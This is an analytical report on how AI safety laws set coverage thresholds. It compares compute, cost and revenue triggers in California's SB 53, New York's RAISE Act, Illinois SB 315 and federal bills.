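Legislators can also let an official change the threshold, as the AI Act does. The California Assembly committee that analysed SB 1047 recognized that the hard part is deciding which way to move it. Heim and Koessler add two reasons to raise it even as methods improve: falling costs might push developers who cannot afford the duties over the threshold, and society might become better at withstanding attacks.

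A compute threshold low enough to cover V3 could be expensive for small developers. The EU would have had to lower its threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also have covered other companies able to spend about $6 million on a training run. Drafters have usually tried to exempt such companies.

The number of models covered by the existing thresholds is uncertain. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be. Of the 33, only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26. In May 2026, CSIS still counted only three models above 10^26.

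Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number of known models is far below that projection. According to Transformer, few companies attempted very large runs in 2025 because they were short of chips and because training models to reason offered similar gains at much lower cost. Transformer also reports that this reasoning training, which follows pre-training, was becoming nearly as expensive as pre-training itself. If so, Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training is out of date, and a law that follows it would miss a large share of the compute.

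The count is probably also low because some developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's index table from May 2026 has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so several newer models may well be above 10^26. Compute is easier to estimate for the leading open-weight models because their developers publish more. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, all released in December 2025 or January 2026, had estimated compute between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

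### Influence on lawmakers

It is hard to show that V3 changed any law. US officials tested DeepSeek's models, but CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covers capability and cost and makes no recommendation about thresholds. The clearest documented political parallel involves a later Chinese model, Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how K3 helped David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, argue against regulation in general.

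New York's distillation clause may have been a response to DeepSeek, since it became law after V3 had made the technique famous, but the timing alone does not prove it. The compute thresholds barely changed. The EU kept 10^25 operations when it amended the AI Act in 2026, and California kept 10^26 in SB 53, which Newsom signed nine months after V3's release.

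## California's SB 53 (2025)

Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. While SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to release it but requires the developer to disclose how it handles the risk. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

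### The trigger

The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), reaches the companies it covers through four definitions:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power.
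- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers it. The law would not cover that developer if it had followed Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training. The text does not mention operations used to generate synthetic data, which Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes, or to train a teacher model for distillation.

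SB 53 is less clear about what happens when one company modifies another's model. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person has used, so a start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24 probably stays out of scope. On the same reading, if one company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company added 5 × 10^25, neither would be a frontier developer, even though the total would be 1.3 × 10^26.

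In a September 2025 letter, the trade associations CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet asked for a clearer rule in the bill stating that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the letter. The final text of the bill contains no such statement.

### What each tier owes

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

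| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model, covering its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
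| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let employees who work on these risks report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of each model's risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played | No | Yes |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
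| Give employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never publishes its report breaks the law but faces no fine under that section, although an employee can sue over retaliation. The maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million, less than 1% of the roughly $140 million that 10^26 operations cost at $2 per chip-hour.

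### What the governor's experts advised

Newsom's working group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published its final report in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorted possible thresholds into four kinds. A threshold can measure the developer (its revenue or number of employees), the money or compute that went into the model, the model itself (its test results) or its impact (its number of users). The report proposed choosing among them by how early a developer can know the figure, how easily people can measure it and whether outsiders can verify it.

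They advised against using training compute alone and thought it might work best as an easy first filter. Their reasons largely match Hooker's, but they also noted that compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. SB 53 departs from this advice in its lower tier, where compute is the only numerical test. The upper tier adds revenue, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

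Bommasani and colleagues also cautioned against generic tests of company size. Small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had shown, and a size test can cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. SB 53 does not cover those huge companies unless they also train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it also leaves out efficient models such as DeepSeek's V3, which took a thirtieth of that amount.

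According to the same report, however, a law meant to encourage start-ups might exempt small businesses by revenue or number of employees. Both supporters and critics of SB 53 could therefore quote it. In their September letter, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet used the warning about size tests to argue that the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of the developer's size. A year earlier, CalChamber's coalition had worried that SB 1047 would burden start-ups.

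The experts considered tests of risk and measures of real-world impact promising because these relate most closely to the purpose of a safety law. But they saw no agreement on which evaluations to trust, and noted that the developer of an open model may not know how people use it. SB 53 uses neither risk tests nor impact measures to decide which developers it covers.

The working group had published a draft in March. In a response titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI recommended pairing compute with capability thresholds. They also suggested lighter duties for smaller companies as a way to resolve disputes over a single threshold. SB 53 has such tiers, but its scope includes no capability test. Arnold and Bernardo warned that legislators would probably leave out any means of updating the definitions unless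 somebody pushed for it. The working group's final report calls for mechanisms to change the thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metrics.

### How the bill changed between July and September

The table compares the bill's text of 8 July 2025, the amendments Wiener accepted at a committee hearing on 16 July, and the enacted law.

| | Text of 8 July | July committee amendments | Enacted law |
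|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for full duties | None | Above $100 million | Above $500 million, including affiliates |
| Duties of smaller companies above 10^26 operations | Full | None | Light |
| Models covered | All the developer's foundation models, unless it excluded those without material catastrophic risk | No change | Frontier models only |
| Operations counted | Training, with no rule on later modifications | Training and later modifications | No change |
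| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who can change the definition | Attorney General, from 2027 | No change | Legislature |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the revenue test in the July amendments, citing the working group's doubts about compute, and said the test would avoid undue burdens on smaller start-ups. The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month. The same amendments deleted a legislative finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers".

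The committee also proposed the audits, citing the working group's support for outside assessment and a similar requirement in New York's RAISE Act. It delayed them until 2030 so that a market of qualified auditors could develop.

The later changes are harder to trace. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the bill left an Assembly committee in weaker form on 29 August and legislators had weakened it again by 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the 2 September version already included the $500 million figure. The final amendments added the two tiers.

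Wiener's communications director attributed the changes to discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener told the newspaper he could not recall many of the details. Adam Billen, a witness for the bill, testified that the last round of changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to a CalMatters transcript. The committee wrote only that the amendments addressed "opposition concerns".

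None of these accounts identifies who asked for the $500 million test, the end of the audits or the loss of the Attorney General's power. The trade associations' letter gives some indirect evidence. The associations complained that the revenue test exempted risky small developers, so they are unlikely to have asked for a higher threshold. They also called a $1 million fine excessive, so they are more likely to have supported cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million.

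The final amendments reduced duties for some developers and added them for others. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations would have owed full duties under the July amendments but owes light ones under the law. A company with such a model and no revenue would have owed nothing under the July amendments but now owes the light duties. Billen presented these new duties for small developers as one purpose of the final amendments.

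Limiting the law to frontier models more clearly reduced its coverage. The July version of the bill covered all of a developer's foundation models if one of them exceeded 10^26 operations, except any that the developer excluded as posing no material catastrophic risk. Under the final law, a large company that distils its best model into a small one using 10^24 operations does not have to report on the small model, though the law encourages it to report incidents involving that model. The whistleblower chapter still refers to foundation models, so an employee who reports a danger from the small model is legally protected.

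The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, and the new definition could have included capability. But the Attorney General could not have extended it to less well-resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, without new legislation. The enacted law moved this role to the state's Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. SB 53 is therefore less adaptable than SB 1047, which would have let a state agency change the compute threshold, even though Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for not keeping pace with technology.

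Some official documents still contained outdated information after the amendments. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) correctly describes the department's new role, but it also reprints a statement by Wiener and a letter from supporters that still say the Attorney General can change the definition.

### Why revenue replaced training cost

The committee said the revenue test would protect start-ups, but did not compare it with SB 1047's $100 million cost criterion. The working group's report comes closest to explaining the choice of revenue over cost. Bommasani and colleagues thought monetary cost was difficult to calibrate across developers. Under SB 1047, for example, two companies with identical models could have fallen on opposite sides of the threshold because one ran its chips more efficiently.

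Revenue avoids this problem because it does not depend on the price of a chip-hour or the efficiency of a training run. It also adds information beyond the compute threshold, which a cost criterion largely repeats.

A hypothetical laboratory has raised $4 billion from investors, has no sales and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of the chips' rated speed, the training costs about $420 million, so SB 1047 would have imposed its full duties. Under SB 53, the laboratory has only the light duties. It does not have to publish a framework or summarize its risk assessments, and if it keeps the model in-house, it does not have to publish the basic report either. If its sales reach $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028.

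If a company with $10 billion in revenue controls the laboratory, the law adds the two companies' revenues together, and the laboratory must meet the full duties at once. The law does not count the revenue of a minority investor without control. The July amendments did not combine revenues, so a large company could have avoided the law by training its models in a subsidiary without sales.

A retailer with $200 billion in revenue that trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^25 operations has no obligations under SB 53, even if its own tests show that the model can help someone build a biological weapon. No official can designate the model for regulation, as the European Commission could. If the retailer starts another round of reinforcement learning that will take 3 × 10^25 operations, the total will be 1.1 × 10^26 and the retailer will become a large frontier developer.

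The laboratory is the more awkward case for a revenue test because it is at the frontier and can easily afford the paperwork. A spending test, like the one in Michigan's bill, could cover it. The retailer is exempt because of the compute threshold, so changing the revenue test would not cover it. The legislature partly recognized both gaps. It stated in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

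### Where capability went

SB 53 addresses capability in the framework that a large frontier developer must write, but does not use capability to decide which developers the law covers. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it takes the results of its assessments into account before a release.

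Companies were already using capability thresholds. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving beginners real help in making known biological threats, which would put them past the company's threshold for high risk. It also cited Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The committee wanted developers to publish their thresholds so that outside experts could test models against them.

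SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and choose their own tests. A model's weak test results do not exempt its developer from the law, but the developer has a reason to set high thresholds, since a model that stays below them may need fewer safeguards under the developer's framework. After publishing the framework, the developer must comply with it or risk the $1 million penalty. It can relax a threshold later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

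The July amendments would have required a developer to report to the Attorney General the first time a model reached one of the developer's dangerous-capability or catastrophic-risk thresholds. Legislators later removed that duty, which would have given the state quicker notice. The state may now learn of such a result from the public summary at a model's release or from the confidential summaries on internal use.

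### The first year in force

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since adopted much of its design. It creates no public register of covered companies, so each developer has to work out whether the law applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues had warned about this arrangement, citing research on an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance".

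Public estimates give only a rough idea of which developers are in scope. Epoch AI estimates that models from xAI and Anthropic exceed 10^26 operations. Anthropic had supported the bill, and in its letter to the legislature it named itself as an example of a developer the bill would govern. Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is below the threshold, but this does not show that OpenAI is exempt, because unreleased models and training runs that have only just begun also count.

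By early December 2026, none of the deadlines for the state's own reports had passed. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The incident summaries will leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets, so they may not show which companies consider themselves covered.

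The law lists factors for the department to consider, and the list resembles the working group's. The department should prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. The committee expected that the department might recommend criteria based on capability as well as new numbers. The department must also consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, and align its recommendations with any definition in federal law that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

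## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that followed

In June 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California legislature, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, only after legislative leaders had agreed to replace almost all of it. The replacement uses the trigger in SB 53 instead of the original one, which resembled the trigger in SB 1047.

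### The trigger passed in June 2025

Under the text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model could become a frontier model in either of two ways:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million
- its developer produced it by knowledge distillation from a model of that size and cost, at a compute cost above $5 million

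The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models. Before deploying a frontier model, large developers had to write a safety protocol and publish it with any necessary redactions. They could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 had a similar ban, but SB 53 does not.

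Like SB 1047, the bill measured compute cost at market prices for cloud computing when training began, but it counted only the "final training run", not earlier experiments. It gave no official the power to change the thresholds and did not adjust them for inflation.

Anyone who trained a model of the first kind had spent over $100 million on it and was therefore a large developer. So the separate test of total spending mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

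The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, had no minimum cost for distilled models, so a large developer would have needed a safety protocol even for a small model it distilled for $50,000. By June, legislators had added a $5 million minimum. This helped the largest companies most, because developers that had spent less than $100 million in total were exempt anyway.

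The Chamber of Progress said the early bill would "effectively crown the existing tech giants" while small developers got "tied up in red tape", according to MeriTalk's *New York's AI Legislation Sparks Industry Backlash*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the $100 million test.

### The distillation clause

The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. Large companies routinely do this with their own models. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper.

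In a May 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, Bores said the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek". Its purpose was to keep later developers, especially those overseas, from introducing the same risks as the first developers without the same duties. He added that the clause would not have covered DeepSeek's V3, because the model V3 learned from had not used 10^26 operations. The clause was meant for a future developer like DeepSeek that learned from a larger model and offered its product in New York.

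Suppose that a laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of the chips' rated speed, this cost about $420 million. Someone then uses its outputs to train a smaller model that performs almost as well, with 50 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24 operations

4.5 × 10^24 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 3.2 million chip-hours, or about $6.3 million

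The smaller model was trained with less than a twentieth of the operations in SB 53's threshold for frontier models, so it is not a frontier model in California, whoever developed it. Its cost was high enough to make it a frontier model under the June text, but that text covered its developer only if the developer also met the spending test.

| Who trains the smaller model | Total spent on frontier models | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 |
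|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory that trained the large model | $426 million | Covered | Model not covered |
| Another company, for the first time | $6.3 million | Not covered | Model not covered |
| Another company, with its sixteenth such model | $101 million | Covered | Model not covered |

The clause therefore worked best against large laboratories. Bores said in TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025) that anyone releasing a smaller version of a frontier model would "still have the same responsibilities". The clause was much weaker against the newcomers that had prompted it. In the podcast interview, Bores calculated that a company would need about 20 distilled models at $5 million each to reach $100 million. A company that copied DeepSeek's methods and trained one excellent model for $6 million would have had no obligations.

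The wording left other gaps. The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, so a model distilled from a distilled model would not count. The student had to be smaller than its teacher, but the bill did not specify whether to compare total or active parameters. The capability criterion, "similar or equivalent capabilities", had no benchmark or minimum score, so a developer whose model scored 10% below its teacher could have argued either way.

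A company distilling another developer's model, unlike one distilling its own, might also have been unable to tell whether the clause applied. It could calculate its own training cost, but developers seldom publish the figures that would show whether the teacher model had passed 10^26 operations and $100 million.

### Governor Hochul's rewrite

Hochul had until the end of 2025 to sign the bill, veto it, or sign it on condition that the legislature later pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reported that on 9 December she sent the sponsors a proposal to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with the language of SB 53, with minimal changes. An unnamed source told Transformer that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling".

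The technology industry had campaigned against the bill for months. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the opponents and reported that one industry group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors said large technology companies had spent "millions" on lobbying.

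Hochul's proposal gave the industry much of what it wanted. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the proposal removed key provisions the industry opposed. The American Prospect noted that Tech:NYC, an industry association, had said it wanted the RAISE Act to be more like California's law. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul, as had supporters of the bill, so the fundraisers alone explain little about why she proposed the changes.

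Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) also quoted an argument for matching California on its merits, which was that two states with a similar framework would have "just created a national standard, which is what the country needs". Gounardes defended the original version, comparing it to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini".

Hochul at first treated the proposal as her best offer, but the sponsors rejected it. They then won several additions to the California text, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, even if they only have reasonable grounds to believe one has happened. Their safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas Hochul's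 draft used the word "approach" instead of "handle". A new state office oversees the law.

The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases and the test based on compute cost. Route Fifty points out that a revenue test misses many developers with rich investors but few sales, as well as Chinese companies, which also tend to have lower revenue. Missing the first group matters more, because few Chinese companies would have met the original test either. The leading Chinese models with published details have used far less than 10^26 operations.

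In a memo issued when she signed the bill, Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This fairly describes the term "unreasonable risk", which developers would have had to interpret for themselves. The wish to match California explains the change in trigger from computing cost to revenue better than her objection does, since $100 million of computing at published prices is about as specific as $500 million of revenue. The National Law Review describes the revenue test as part of an effort to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

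Both sides claimed success. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

### What the amendment changed

Hochul signed the chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), on 27 March 2026. It repeals and replaces the original article. Its definitions of a foundation model, frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer match California's, so it has the same two tiers of duties, light and full.

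| | Introduced March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amendment signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | The same, but a distilled model must cost over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company with full duties | Has spent over $100 million on frontier models, including over $5 million on one of them | Has spent over $100 million on frontier models | Has over $500 million in yearly revenue |
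| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | 5% of total training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty for later violations | 15% of total training compute cost | $30 million | $3 million |

Several published summaries mix provisions from these versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the duties, although legislators had removed it by June. The National Law Review combines the $500 million revenue test with the old $100 million cost test and the distillation clause, but the amended text contains neither the cost test nor the clause. A company relying on that summary could wrongly conclude that a model trained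 with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million was exempt.

The amendment also widened the law in some respects. A start-up that trains such a model for $90 million had no duties under the June text and now has the light duties. These duties begin when a developer starts training a frontier model, whereas the June text applied only to developers that had finished training one. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

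Unlike California, New York created a register of large frontier developers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A new office within the Department of Financial Services publishes a list of the companies that have filed and charges them for its running costs.

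Companies still decide for themselves whether they are covered, but anyone can notice if a company's name is missing, which is not possible in California. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, although the office can also charge the company for its unpaid share of the costs.

The office can write rules to implement the law and can consider additional reporting requirements. The text does not authorize it to change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend legislative changes.

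The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and she signed the postponement eight days after that date. On a literal reading, the original trigger, including the distillation clause, was in force for about a week.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same thresholds as California and New York, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and adds yearly outside audits.

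Like California, New York had considered audits and dropped them. Its first bill would have given an auditor access to unredacted documents and required a signed report on whether the developer had complied, how good its internal controls were and what it should improve. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report.

An outside auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its safety framework, but audits do not extend the law to developers or models that do not meet its criteria for coverage.

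Illinois, New York and California use the same two figures to determine whether a large developer is covered, but some of the duties differ. A developer covered in all three states must prepare for an audit in Illinois, file a disclosure statement in New York and protect whistleblowers in California.

### One definition in three states

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, later promoted the definitions that the states share as a national model. Shared definitions appeal to a national company because it can calculate its compute and revenue once, and the same models and subsidiaries count in each state. Bores had seen how much the industry valued consistency between states when he proposed an earlier bill to limit employers' claims to their workers' inventions. He copied a California law exactly, and technology companies supported the bill even though it restricted them.

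However, the direct savings from a shared trigger are probably small. Bores expected the original RAISE Act to cover a single-digit number of companies, or perhaps slightly more. Companies with the money for 10^26 operations can also afford to compare their figures with three sets of thresholds. Most of the compliance work comes from the duties, which still differ. In the Assembly debate, Bores cited an opponent's estimate that complying with the original bill would take one full-time employee.

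The political benefit of uniformity to the states may be greater. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, complaining of "50 discordant" standards. States that use the same definitions can better answer that complaint when Congress considers preempting state law with federal law.

Because all three laws use the same definitions, they miss the same developers and models. A laboratory with rich investors but no sales that trains a model above both of New York's original thresholds would have owed full duties there, but now owes only light ones in each state. The $6.3 million distilled model triggers none of the three laws. Adding a third state places stronger duties on the same companies but gives the public no protection from the others.

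The loss of the distillation clause is less serious than the loss of the cost test. Most of the models the clause would have covered come from large laboratories, which must already assess the more capable models they distil from. But those assessments do not show whether the smaller model kept the larger model's safeguards, and a developer may release the smaller model's weights when it would never release the larger model's. The loss of the cost test matters more because well-funded laboratories without revenue can train models as dangerous as anyone's.

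If New York had kept its original trigger, state officials might also have learned how many companies a spending test adds, or whether developers can apply a distillation clause in practice. With one shared trigger, the states can compare reporting deadlines and audits but not ways of deciding who must comply.

A shared definition is also harder to revise. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. If California's legislature then adopted a spending test or a capability criterion, New York and Illinois would each have to pass a new law or give up the uniformity that was a main argument for copying California.

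## Bills in the US Congress, 2023 to 2025

Members of Congress drafted federal AI proposals while the states were writing their laws, but none of the proposals below has become law. Most use the same compute threshold, 10^26 operations, but they differ in which other criteria they combine with it and in who may change it.

| Proposal | Number | Other criteria | Who may change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
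| Hawley-Blumenthal framework, September 2023 | None | Sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses | Not specified |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Joint test: also general-purpose, or intended for a dangerous field | Not specified |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill, April 2024 | 10^24 operations, then 80% on a benchmark | Tiers: compute brings testing, and test scores bring permits | A new agency |
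| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Joint test: as in the framework, and also accessible to US users | Congress, after advice from the Commerce Department |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | None | The Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, 2026 version | More than 10^26 operations, 10 million monthly users or 10 million monthly downloads | Alternative test: any one of these, or a risky capability | The Federal Trade Commission, for the numbers |

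### From a licence to a review

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a short framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The framework set no numerical threshold, so a company whose model was somewhat weaker than GPT-4 could not have known whether it needed a licence. The framework remained a statement of principles.

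Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations the following month. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King adopted it in a framework in April 2024 (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The framework defined a frontier model as one that was trained with computing power above this threshold and was either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Developers would need a licence before releasing such a model, and the type of licence would depend on the model's risk. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, and a riskier one only for release to vetted customers.

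The senators wrote that terrorists or hostile states might one day use such models to cause widespread harm, and cited testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond. They also wanted to avoid shutting out new companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, welcomed the framework but objected that it dealt only with misuse. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

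The framework had little immediate effect. Soon afterwards, a bipartisan Senate report on AI largely avoided the subject of catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

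The bill dropped the licence requirement. A developer would have had to test its model with an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, then notify the office before release. The office would have had up to 90 days to review the model and could have prohibited its release if the developer had not done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. The office could not have required tests for other risks, so the bill did not resolve MIRI's objection.

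The second part of the joint test would have excluded very few models. Almost any model above 10^26 operations is general-purpose, so the condition would mainly have exempted specialised systems such as a very large weather model. The clause on models designed for biology or cyber work, which seems meant to address the danger from specialist tools, also applied only above 10^26 operations. The senators did not adopt the executive order's much lower threshold for biological models.

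The bill also added a condition that the model "is accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this conflicts with reviewing models before release, because the public cannot use them yet. A court would probably have read the clause as covering models intended for US users, but the drafters could have made this clear with a few more words.

The Commerce Secretary would have had to recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do to increase the five risks. Congress would then have had to pass a new law to adopt those changes.

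The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called the bill the first federal legislation for robust oversight of frontier systems. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the group's president, Brad Carson, described it as a "launchpad for action next Congress". The sponsors introduced it on 19 December, about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended. Romney was retiring, and the bill lapsed in committee.

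### A number that only Congress can change

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This is the only criterion for coverage. The bill therefore covers the large weather model that the Romney bill would have exempted, as well as a system from a laboratory with no revenue, which would have only light duties under SB 53.

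A covered developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. It could not release the system unless it complied, and the penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a system that had done badly in every test, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the scheme as "pre-market approvals".

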